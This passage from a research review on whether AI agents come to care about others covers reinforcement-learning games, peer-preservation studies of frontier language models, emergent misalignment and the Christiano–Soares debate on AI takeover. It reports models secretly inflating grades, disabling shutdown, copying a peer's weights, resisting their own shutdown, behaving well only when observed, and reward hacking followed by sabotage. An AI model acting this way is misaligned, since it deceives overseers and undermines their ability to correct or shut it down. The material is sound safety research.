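In another maze, the leader's apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, where there are few places to go. Some helpers with a short look-ahead blocked the entrance, which kept the leader's options open but left it worse off because it couldn't reach the apple. A longer look-ahead fixed the problem in this maze. Immediate choice has another weakness in principle, because a leader that heads straight for the one thing it wants is very predictable and so scores low. The method doesn't require knowing the leader's goals, but it does require a good model of how the leader behaves. In the foraging and tag experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues computed the helper's reward directly from the leader's policy.

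Yang and colleagues tried a similar remedy, training an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of 110 new layouts, an assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. This approach also requires someone to decide how much of the user's reward to give up for the bystander. The assistant has to know what actions each bystander can take, which gets harder as more people share the space.

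### Letting selection choose the reward

In all these methods, a person wrote the concern into the objective. Wang and colleagues asked whether selection could produce it instead. Each of their agents received its ordinary reward plus an internal one,

u = vᵀ σ(Wᵀf + b),

where f lists how much reward each agent in the game has earned recently. W, b and v are the adjustable numbers of a very small neural network, and σ replaces negative values with zero. Depending on these numbers, an agent could enjoy others' success, dislike it or ignore it. The agents learned their behaviour within a fixed internal reward, while a slower process copied and mutated the internal rewards that did best.

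The result depended on which score determined the reward networks that were passed on. When every agent had its own reward network, played with randomly chosen partners and passed on that network according to its own score, groups still got about 0 in Cleanup and did only moderately better in Harvest. An agent rewarded for others' success spends time cleaning while its neighbours pick apples, so it scores lower than they do and its reward network is copied less often.

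Wang and colleagues found two arrangements that worked. In one, they ranked agents by recent cooperation and grouped those of similar rank, so that cooperators mostly benefited other cooperators. This grouping made no difference if the agents had no internal reward. In the other, all five players in a game shared one reward network, which survived according to the group's total score, while each player's policy survived according to its own. Both arrangements did about as well as a hand-designed internal reward.

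In Cleanup, the network that evolved under group selection was simple, and Wang and colleagues interpret it as treating other agents' rewards as rewarding. The network that evolved in Harvest was more complicated, perhaps because agents there also have to stop others from picking too much.

The experimenters didn't write the concern for others themselves, but they supplied much of what it needed to evolve. They gave each agent perfect knowledge of the others' rewards, and they either scored reward networks by the group's results or measured cooperation and sorted agents by it. The concern was also tested in few new situations. Random pairing forced a shared reward network to work with many different policies, but always in the game in which it had evolved. Since the two games produced different networks, one that had evolved in Cleanup might not have worked well in Harvest.

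### Where the concern came from

In these experiments, agents gave up reward for another's benefit only when other agents' results played a part in their training. Those results entered through a term in the reward function, an estimate of the other agent's situation or options, or the selection criterion. Agents trained without any of these left the river dirty, the fridge open and the bystander in the corner. None of the studies found an agent that was rewarded only for its own results and still accepted a lasting loss for another's sake.

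We would expect this result from the way these experiments worked. Helping nearly always lowered the helper's own reward, and training removes behavior that lowers reward without bringing any in return. An agent that lost 1 unit of reward per step would not take even the single step needed to close the fridge. We can learn much less from these experiments about situations where helping doesn't lower the helper's reward, or lowers it so little that training would barely discourage it. The researchers also designed most of these games to make selfish learning fail, and did not look for faint signs of concern in selfish agents.

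The added concern also covered only what the designers had specified. The agent that gave heavy weight to one neighbour's garden made another neighbour walk further, and the assistants devoted to a user sometimes froze a bystander. Concern might generalise more widely, but these experiments did not test agents on new kinds of beneficiary.

They also left open how long such concern would last after its source was removed. A researcher could test this by letting McKee and colleagues' altruistic agents learn to clean the river, then removing the second term from their reward and continuing to train them. The old preferences that lasted in the coloured-shape mazes barely reduced those agents' reward, but an agent misses out on apples while it cleans the river, so further training would reward it for dropping the habit.

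## Language-model agents that protect other agents

The agents in those games began training with no knowledge of the world, so any concern for others had to come from the rewards or the selection that researchers set up. Large language models begin reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. For a text made up of the words x₁, x₂, …, x_T, this stage, known as pre-training, adjusts the network to reduce

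L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If a story says that a soldier went back for a wounded friend, a model that gave "back" a probability of 0.5 loses 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 loses 4.6. Learning how loyal people behave therefore lowers the loss. So does learning how traitors behave, because people write about them too.

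Pre-training leaves a model able to imitate many kinds of character, and later stages influence which kind users encounter. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy example answers. Developers then train it to give answers that people or other models prefer, and often use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. The reward function for a programming task may have no term for anyone's welfare, but developers apply it to a network that already has dispositions learned from human text, so the learned objective is not arbitrary even if the reward function is.

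### Protecting a peer from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether a model would protect another model it had worked with. The eight models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and three models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). In scenarios set in a fictional company, the model under test either graded another model's work or managed the server files that held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. If it did its task faithfully, the company would shut the other model down.

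The instructions never mentioned protecting anyone. The tested model learned about the other model, its peer, from notes on their past collaboration. These notes described the peer as cooperative, mixed or uncooperative, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models protected peers in some trials. They gave a peer better grades than it deserved, disabled its shutdown, or copied its weights to another server. In some cases a model did its task properly when it expected people to be watching, and protected the peer when it did not. The models protected a peer more often the more cooperative it was, at rates of up to 99%, but they protected uncooperative peers too.

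*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports figures from an earlier version of the study, which had seven models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a cooperative peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. These are peak rates for particular models in particular tasks, not rates for language models in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead mostly refused openly to do tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, calling them unethical and sometimes trying to talk the user out of the shutdown. An open refusal protects the peer for the moment but leaves the decision with the people in charge.

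Most models also resisted their own shutdown more when they knew a peer existed. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in an average of 31% of trials with a peer present and 1% without one. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang) found the same effect in a separate experiment with four models. With a peer, the rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. A model might value its own survival partly for the peer's sake, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote in one case that its peer would "lose its partner". But mentioning a peer also changes the story the model is continuing, and may just draw more attention to the shutdown.

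In these scenarios, the models protected another model's continued operation, or at least the possibility of running it again. The tasks did not show whether the other model was doing well by any standard of its own.

### What held up in a replication

A 2026 replication reran the central tests on five of the models: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. It covered only the kinds of behaviour for which the original effects were statistically significant. In most scenarios, the models again protected peers more when those peers had been more cooperative.

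The size of the effect was less stable. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash in their unchanged setup, their results also differed from the ones they had published. Google may have changed the model without renaming it, in which case the 99.7% rate came from a version that nobody outside the company can still test.

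The replicators also gave some models a human colleague instead of an AI peer. The history of collaboration stayed the same, but a low grade would now get the colleague fired. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how much the models protected the human and the AI. The models had evidently noticed the change, because a separate model that read their reports judged them to be about a person in at least 99.8% of cases.

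The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the rates are the same, and how large a difference could go undetected depends on the number of runs. The replication's text lists 50 runs per condition, but its table of settings lists 100. If both true rates are near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 20 percentage points with 50 runs each and 14 with 100. Any single comparison could therefore have missed a moderate preference for AI peers or for humans, but it would have revealed a preference so strong that models rescued AIs and let humans lose their jobs.

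The replicators ran two further tests to find where the behaviour comes from. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, larger models tended to protect peers less, although the rate did not fall with every increase in size. Some of what the smaller models did may have been error. The smallest model looked up its history with the peer in about 46% of runs, which rose to about 99% when the replicators added a reminder. Concern for a particular partner should also depend on who the partner is, but protection in this family only occasionally increased with the peer's cooperativeness.

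The other test followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training. The replicators added up its rates for the four kinds of misbehaviour, averaged over the three kinds of peer. The total was 16.3 after supervised fine-tuning, 17.5 after a stage of training on preferred answers, and 15.1 in the final model. Over the same period, the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, but the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who checked only for copied weights would have concluded that training had nearly solved the problem. However, this is only one model, and the total may have stayed nearly constant partly by coincidence, since one kind of misbehaviour doesn't have to rise when another falls.

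### Comfort, help and favouritism

Most interactions between AI agents are more ordinary than saving a peer from shutdown. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how models treat each other at work. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another for its own sake, independently of its usefulness. This is close to terminal value, but its idea of welfare is broader than expected reward because it allows for experiences and preferences. Whether language models have any welfare in this sense is unsettled, but a model can behave as if others do.

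Cassel and colleagues tested Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven settings. Four of the settings give a good idea of the range:

- As a manager, the model saw a reviewer insult a subagent that it had sent to write some code. It could comfort the subagent or report the reviewer.
- As a coworker, it had filled a shared computing queue with its own jobs when another agent arrived and could not run any. It could give up some of its places.
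- As a peer, it read messages from an agent that was struggling with a difficult proof.
- As a researcher, it had to build an experiment that might be bad for the model under study, such as an impossible task that could cause signs of distress.

Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard on average and GPT-5.5 the least, but the ranking varied a lot between settings. Grok 4.3 rarely comforted anyone but was the most willing to give up places in the queue. Claude tended to offer sympathy more than material help, while GPT tended to do the opposite. Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted the insulted subagent in 43% of runs when they were managers, but supported the struggling agent in only 14% when they were peers. No model reported the abusive reviewer in more than 10% of its runs.

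In the researcher setting, nobody asked the models to protect the subject. When the experiment involved an impossible task, Claude still built in an exit for the subject in 29% of cases, GPT in 18% and Gemini in 2%. The models protected the subject more often when the user described the work as AI welfare research than when they called it safety research or gave no reason.

Some of these results suggest that the models were not responding only to how the other agent fared. Claude and Gemini treated members of their own model family better than outsiders, while Grok treated other Groks worse. Averaged over all settings, own-family and other-family rates differed by up to 13 percentage points. Often the only difference between the recipients was their label. Cassel and colleagues note that a model might reasonably trust its own family more because it has a better idea of how its members think.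 Trust is a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't explain why an insult to an outsider should matter less.

Claude's regard also grew when the other agent expressed more distress and shrank when helping required a larger sacrifice. Weak terminal concern would produce this pattern, just as a small caring coefficient makes an agent close the fridge but not clean the whole kitchen. Politeness would produce it too. Cassel and colleagues therefore call what they measured "apparent" welfare regard, and say that a model that protects its subjects may have a general aversion to anything that looks like harm.

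In 2026, outside the laboratory, agents that OpenAI was running attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and found that agents joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers", and that some risked their own task scores to test techniques for the others. Risking their scores was a real sacrifice by the standard of the game experiments, where selfish agents made none. It is unclear who the sacrifice was for, because an agent that thinks of the whole swarm as itself gives up nothing by helping another member.

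### Loyalty, caution or a cue

Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the peer-preservation study, told Kahn that her team does not know why the models behave as they do. Explanations mentioned in the study include role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned from safety training, and possibly a genuine motive to preserve others.

The main pattern fits well with the idea that the models imitate human loyalty. People bend rules for colleagues they like, and the models protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones. People also do this for other people, so a model that copied them should protect an employee about as readily as an AI, which is roughly what the replication found. If AI systems had an instinct to side with their own kind, there should have been a clear gap. The favouritism towards model families suggests that labels matter in some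 settings, but Grok's bias against other Groks makes it hard to call this solidarity. Looking for the behaviour straight after pre-training would test the imitation idea directly, but the replicators could not do this with OLMo, because at that stage it cannot use the tools that the tasks require. The tendency was already there by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages did not remove it.

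Over-broad safety training explains Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior better than that of the other models. Haiku called the shutdown harmful and said that its peer deserved an appeal, as one would expect from a model that has learned not to harm others and counts AI systems among them. Kahn points out that Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells it not to help harm others, apparently meaning humans, and also describes the company's efforts to preserve the weights of retired models. But safety training also teaches models not to deceive their users or interfere with oversight, and a model that secretly raises a grade breaks those rules. If safety training had a strong effect, open refusals like Haiku's should have been more common.

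The scenarios may also prompt the behaviour. A trust score of 9.5 in a file about a partner who is about to be shut down looks like a deliberate hint. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that earlier cases of self-preservation nearly vanished when the prompt no longer stressed how important the model's goal was. Song replied that her team's prompts had no such language. Her team also saw the behaviour in Gemini 3.1 Pro when they used the software that companies use to run agents, but the story around the task was still fictional. The framing effects that Cassel and colleagues found also suggest that cues in the scenarios affect the behaviour. The replication's tests of reasoning effort suggest the same, since more reasoning raised the rate of the behaviour for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

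Kimi K2.5, at least, did not simply misunderstand its instructions. In 99% of its misaligned runs, it wrote in its reasoning that its behavior conflicted with them and then gave a justification. A model playing a loyal character in a story might write the same thing, so the reasoning doesn't show whether the model is loyal or role-playing. The difference may matter little in practice. If a model plays loyal characters whenever its situation resembles a story about loyalty, and its work often does, other agents will benefit and overseers will be worse off.

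Models may also protect peers because they are useful, and nobody has properly excluded this explanation. A cooperative peer is a better partner for future tasks, so the trust score doesn't separate what a model owes the peer from how useful the peer is. Models also protect uncooperative peers, which suggests that usefulness isn't the only reason. An experimenter could test this further by replacing the peer with an equally useful database. If models rescue the database too, they are probably being careful with valuable files. Another good test would have the peer ask to be shut down. A model that cared about the peer's preferences should then allow the shutdown, while a model following a rule against deleting other models would still save the peer.

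### Asking models to weigh humans against AIs

A more direct way to find out what models value is to ask them to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order reversed and fitted a utility to each outcome, which they treated as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is then

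P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better and rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Their utilities also became more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping pre-training text. If that is right, one large model's concern for others is probably a fair guide to another's, and neither model's utility function resembles one drawn at random.

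Mazeika and colleagues compared how much language models value the welfare of different beings. They asked about different amounts of welfare for each, such as a number of lives or years of healthy life, and fitted the utility curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the amount. They found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. It would also give up about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

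The exchange rates look more exact than they are. If one healthy year for an AI has a utility 1 higher than one healthy year for a person, and a is 0.5 for people, then one AI year is worth e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4, human years. If a were 0.25, it would be worth e^(1/0.25), or about 55. Because the formula is exponential, a small error in the fitted curve can turn a slight preference into a very large ratio.

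Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, question whether such choices reflect values at all. They reason that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements from the earlier study, from least to most desirable. For example, a statement about treating an illness might range from slight relief to a full cure. Models chose between each version and the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if its rate of choosing the statement never fell as the statement improved.

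| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest version did worse than the middle one in both columns, so coherence did not consistently increase with scale. Reasoning helped more than size did. The test is strict, because a single small dip in seven numbers counts as a failure. If the numbers came in random order without ties, only about one comparison in 5,000 would pass, so the models are far from random. But a model that always picks the same statement also passes, even though it shows no sensitivity to the quality of the version.

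Ajayi and colleagues left out the statements about legal rights for AIs and did not repeat the comparisons of human and AI welfare. Their results still cast doubt on the exchange rates, which assume that a model's preference changes smoothly as the amount at stake changes. GPT-4o's answers suggest that it gave AI wellbeing some weight, at least when it had to pick a letter, but they are poor evidence of how much. Even the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested chose their highest-ranked option only a little over 60% of the time when they could answer freely, and no model in that study had to give up anything to help an AI.

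### Training that removes concern for others

A disposition that comes from text can also change when the training data changes. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant answered a user's request with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, it also sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised Nazi ideology.

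On eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers. For the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. Similarly, training on one coloured shape changed the maze agents' attraction to other shapes, but emergent misalignment affects a much wider range of behaviour.

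In control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. In the requested case, the assistant was helping the user rather than quietly harming them. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content. Since the model can already imitate many characters, the easiest way for training to produce such answers may be to make it act as a character who doesn't care what happens to people. Consistent with this, other researchers found that this kind of training strengthens an internal feature associated with toxic characters.

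The change can occur even in a model that has had no safety training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been through pre-training, and it too gave misaligned answers at a high rate. Models can even pick up harmful traits from data that seems to have no moral content. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model could become misaligned itself, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

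Much of the original disposition survived, since 80% of GPT-4o's answers to the main questions were still acceptable. In later work that Betley and colleagues review, a little further training on harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment, even when the examples came from a different field. The same work found that at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure to cause the misalignment. The tests mostly measured what models say, which Betley and colleagues acknowledge may not predict how much harm the models would do in practice.

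These models learned from bad examples, but an agent in reinforcement learning has to find its own way to get reward. It may do so by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task, such as by fooling the tests that check a program. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking also led to broader misalignment. A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues reported similar misalignment after reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, and it also cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts restored its good behaviour in chat, but not when it worked as an agent. A reward function that doesn't include anyone's welfare can thus weaken a model's existing concern for others if cheating is the easiest way to get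 reward.

None of these studies measured how the retrained models treat other AI systems. Someone could test this by giving the insecure-code models the peer-preservation tasks. If models protect peers because they are too cautious about harm, the retrained models should do it less. If they do it out of loyalty to other AIs, there is no reason to expect a decrease, and a model whose goal is for AIs to enslave humans might do it more.

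## Whether training would leave a small concern for humans

Language models already act as though other agents matter a little, and further training can weaken that tendency. If developers fail to give a much more capable AI the goals they intend, and it takes control away from people, it might still care slightly about humans, or it might treat them as the courier treats the sorter's shelves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect training to leave no concern that would benefit humans. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks they are far too confident. In an online exchange with Soares in 2023, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but he objects to treating death as almost certain after a takeover.

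### How little concern would be enough?

Christiano measures kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth. People kill cows, but not for arbitrarily small benefits. He interprets Soares and Yudkowsky as seeing a 90% chance that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Soares grants that a trillionth, spent in precisely the right way, would give people alive today a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

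The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that captured the rest could leave the Earth its sunlight by giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. Giving up a trillionth of its energy would be too little if the AI had only one star, but more than enough if it had thousands. Christiano accepted a commenter's rough estimate that keeping the Earth habitable would also delay an AI's expansion into space by about a month. That delay may be a bigger sacrifice than the energy, and it would matter more to an impatient AI.

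A small weight in an AI's goals doesn't always produce a small share of its resources. Suppose an AI gives humans a share y, keeps 1 − y for its own project, and puts a weight of ε on the humans. If extra resources are worth less the more each side already has, its objective might be

U = (1 − ε) ln(1 − y) + ε ln y,

and the best choice is y = ε, so a weight of a trillionth buys humans a trillionth. If the value of resources never diminishes, the objective is

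U = (1 − ε)(1 − y) + εy,

and the best choice for any ε below 1/2 is to give humans nothing.

The courier's rewards add up, as in the second formula. It needed a caring coefficient above 0.04 before it would take a detour that reduced its reward by 0.02, and with a coefficient of a trillionth it would wreck the shelves every time. The kitchen and key experiments used the same kind of sum. They show that a modest weight can be enough when helping reduces the agent's other rewards only slightly, but none of them used a weight close to a trillionth. Christiano's definition of kindness avoids this problem by counting resources instead of weights, but predicting kindness in his sense also means predicting how the AI will trade off its goals against each other.

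### Was human kindness an accident?

Soares argues that people became kind because kind ancestors had more children, presumably by winning trust and allies. But other traits could have won these too, such as a record of honesty or a mind that potential partners can inspect, and AIs might merge with their allies instead. An agent that does adopt some of its partners' goals still has to settle how many to adopt, how long to stay patient and how to guard against cheats. Humans settled these questions in one particular way, and Soares expects a very different mind to settle them differently.

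Soares also suspects that empathy depends on a quirk of the brain. People plausibly model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can itself hurt. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, or might represent people differently from how it represents itself. He argues that those who expect kindness anyway are treating an incidental trait of humans, the only example they know, as a general trait of intelligent minds.

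Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of list. Yudkowsky had named about ten circumstances behind human kindness, including the need to trade favours, limited ability to keep track of them, and religion. Christiano points out that if each circumstance adds some kindness, the differences between species should start to average out, so the total varies proportionally less than any single factor. If ten independent factors each contribute 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the total averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 3.2. That is 32% of the average, compared with 100% for a single factor, so few species would end up near zero. But if kindness required all ten circumstances, and each independently had even odds, only one species in 1,024 would be kind.

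Much of the disagreement is about which of these pictures is closer to the truth. Christiano favours the first, because nobody has shown that the circumstances that produced human kindness were unusually favourable or had to occur together. He can also point to similar circumstances in machine learning. AIs learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and training usually rewards kindness to people. Training is also imperfect, and human kindness arose partly from imperfections in evolution.

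Another objection is that people single out kindness because humans happen to be kind. Humans also like art, but that's no reason to expect an AI to like it. Christiano replies that any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind, even if the species itself isn't. People would therefore ask the question whether or not they were kind, so he treats humanity as one fair observation. Soares paraphrases the resulting position as starting near even odds that an AI would be kind, which arguments about human peculiarities could lower to perhaps 10%, but not to 0.1%. A single case can't support a precise figure, but it does count against near-certainty that an AI won't be kind.

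In Wang and colleagues' experiments with evolved reward networks, concern for others evolved under two quite different arrangements but not under random pairing. This suggests that such concern can evolve in more than one way. Since the experimenters chose the arrangements, we can infer little from the result about how often such conditions arise in nature, and even less about how companies train AI.

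Bussmann and colleagues' robots used their own learned values to judge the cat's situation, much as Soares thinks people do when they empathize, so the mechanism doesn't need a human brain. But Bussmann and colleagues coded it by hand, and ordinary training didn't produce anything similar.

### Would training remove a very small concern?

Christiano thinks training exerts almost no pressure against tiny amounts of kindness. Suppose a disposition lowers an agent's average reward by an amount c, and the reward varies from one training run to the next with a standard deviation of 1. It then takes on the order of 1/c² runs to distinguish the agent from one without the disposition. The courier's detour, with c = 0.02, would be detectable after a few thousand runs. If c were a trillionth, detection would take about 10²⁴ runs, far more than anyone could carry out.

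By the same calculation, training would exert almost no direct pressure to create such a concern. It would have to come from the way the network happens to learn. Christiano argues that messy minds give it many chances. If an AI had 1,000 independent preferences, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being kind, the chance of at least one kind preference would be

1 − (1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If all 1,000 preferences had a common source and were kind or unkind together, the chance that any of them was kind would still be only 0.1%. Having many preferences makes kindness more likely only to the extent that they arise separately.

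A disposition may also reduce an AI's performance in training by a much larger fraction than the share of resources the AI would later devote to it. An AI that would one day set aside a trillionth of its resources for humans might hesitate, during training, over any task that harmed someone, and training could easily select against that hesitation. Christiano concedes that evolution mostly shaped human motives before people could reason very well, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. He expects an AI to stop being kind if they train it for long enough on cases where kindness is a serious handicap.

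Brown and Young's maze agents kept old attractions through a second stage of training, which suggests that training leaves values in place when they don't reduce reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret-based training to find the rare levels where pursuing a proxy lost reward and correct the agents there, which suggests that training can remove even values that rarely reduce reward. How well each result applies to a small concern for people depends on how often that concern interferes with a rewarded task, which nobody has measured for any large system.

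### Would a little concern be the right kind?

Even if some concern for humans survived training, it might not help people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI with millions of small preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". Their top guess is that people would still not get a good future.

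An AI's preferences would affect each other. People who want to preserve nature might still eliminate mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. A small concern for humans could also take many forms. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, but they expect that no such preference would form.

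Soares doubts that even humans would try to fulfil another species' existing desires. If people met a young alien civilisation, he thinks they would be more likely to teach it the meaning of friendship. Similarly, an AI that tried to satisfy a baby's present preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

Christiano answers that ordinary helpfulness includes paying attention to how the recipient reacts, and trying something else if they hate the result. He adds that respect for autonomy makes many of the hard choices unnecessary, since a helper who isn't sure can leave people alone. He finds it misleading to say that avoiding murder requires exactly the right form of caring. Soares worries that even if an AI listens to complaints, people could agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

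The exchange made Soares somewhat more open to the idea that there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI with accidental goals would keep people around and warp them in some direction it preferred. Christiano had already warned that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want, and his 50% estimate includes deaths from that cause. His argument about kindness addresses only the claim that an AI would care so little about people either way that it would use them as raw material.

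Another participant argued that if training can leave a trace of kindness, it might also leave a trace of enjoyment in having power over others, and then survival could be worse than death. Christiano thinks spite is much less likely in an AI than in a human, because it brings no benefit in training. McKee and colleagues' selfish agents fit this view, since they stopped firing at each other once they learned that it only reduced their reward. But they offer little reassurance about settings where hurting a rival increases reward.

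In small-scale experiments, agents have shown the wrong kind of concern for others. Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded helpers for another agent's freedom of choice, and the helpers sometimes kept that agent out of a corridor that contained its apple. In Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' kitchen, an agent that judged the next cook's needs by its own cleaned up but didn't disinfect. These results show fairly directly that a slightly wrong measure of welfare can leave the beneficiary no better off. They don't test Christiano's reply, because the beneficiaries had no way to complain. A better test would give the excluded agent a signal for "stop" and the helper a general ability to recognise objections.

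### Do human concepts shape an AI's motives?

Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, questions the comparison with evolution on which much of Soares's case depends. Natural selection could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because for almost all of history nobody had that concept. Language models pick up concepts such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in pre-training, before developers try to shape their behaviour, so later training is more likely to build motives out of those concepts.

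Carlsmith calls a motive human-like if it uses human concepts, which describes the form of a model's motives more than their content. An AI that maximised the number of paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would have a human-like motive in this sense. A model can also understand honesty without being motivated by it. Pre-training teaches the concepts of both cruelty and kindness, so something else has to make the model favour one of them.

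Carlsmith finds some support in current systems. Researchers who look inside models often find features that people can recognise, though such features may also be easier to notice. Fairly simple training has also produced good behaviour that usually carries over to new situations. He complains that pessimists treat strange episodes, such as the erratic early behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence but ignore how rare they have been since. When he wrote the essay, he had seen no convincing case of an AI plotting to take over because it wanted a world humans would find worthless. He still thinks it plausible that current methods produce strange motives, and calls relying on these methods for AIs smarter than humans "extremely dangerous".

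The insecure-code experiments of Betley and colleagues are the strongest evidence on this question. Training models on one narrow kind of bad conduct, writing insecure code, made them hostile in unrelated conversations. The training seems to have worked through a broad, recognisably human idea of a bad character. This supports Carlsmith's claim about concepts and shows how easily training can select the wrong concept. We can't tell from these experiments what a more capable model would do with real power over people.

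Carlsmith also argues that an AI could be safe without having exactly the right kind of concern for humans. It could leave people alone because it rejects certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, whatever it thinks of the outcome. He accepts that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values would probably produce a world worthless to humans. In his analogy, an image classifier can label nearly all photographs correctly even if its concept of a cat differs from ours, but the difference could become obvious if someone used it to generate the most cat-like image possible. He thinks rejecting forbidden actions is more like labelling photographs, so small errors should do less damage.

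On this view, people might survive an AI that had no terminal concern for them. The AI would have to keep to its restrictions even when breaking them would serve its other goals, and it might look for loopholes. Carlsmith regards this as a serious difficulty, but he objects that Yudkowsky and Soares show that an AI's motives will generalise imperfectly and then give too little argument that the imperfections will be catastrophic.

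### Does reinforcement learning produce indifference by default?

Pre-training on human text matters less if future systems learn mainly from reward. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that agents which choose actions by reinforcement learning or by searching through possible plans will tend to be ruthless. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) He recalls a program that evolved to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. It learned to win by default, requesting moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed. Its objective gave no weight to its opponent or to anything else except winning.

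If researchers today searched any realistic family of reward functions, Byrnes would expect *every* resulting AI to behave like a ruthless sociopath, by which he means an agent with no intrinsic concern for whether humans live or die. Having many goals wouldn't help. An AI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous to people as one that wanted only paperclips. This challenges Christiano's hope that messy preferences will include some kindness, because wanting more kinds of office supplies doesn't make an AI more likely to care about people.

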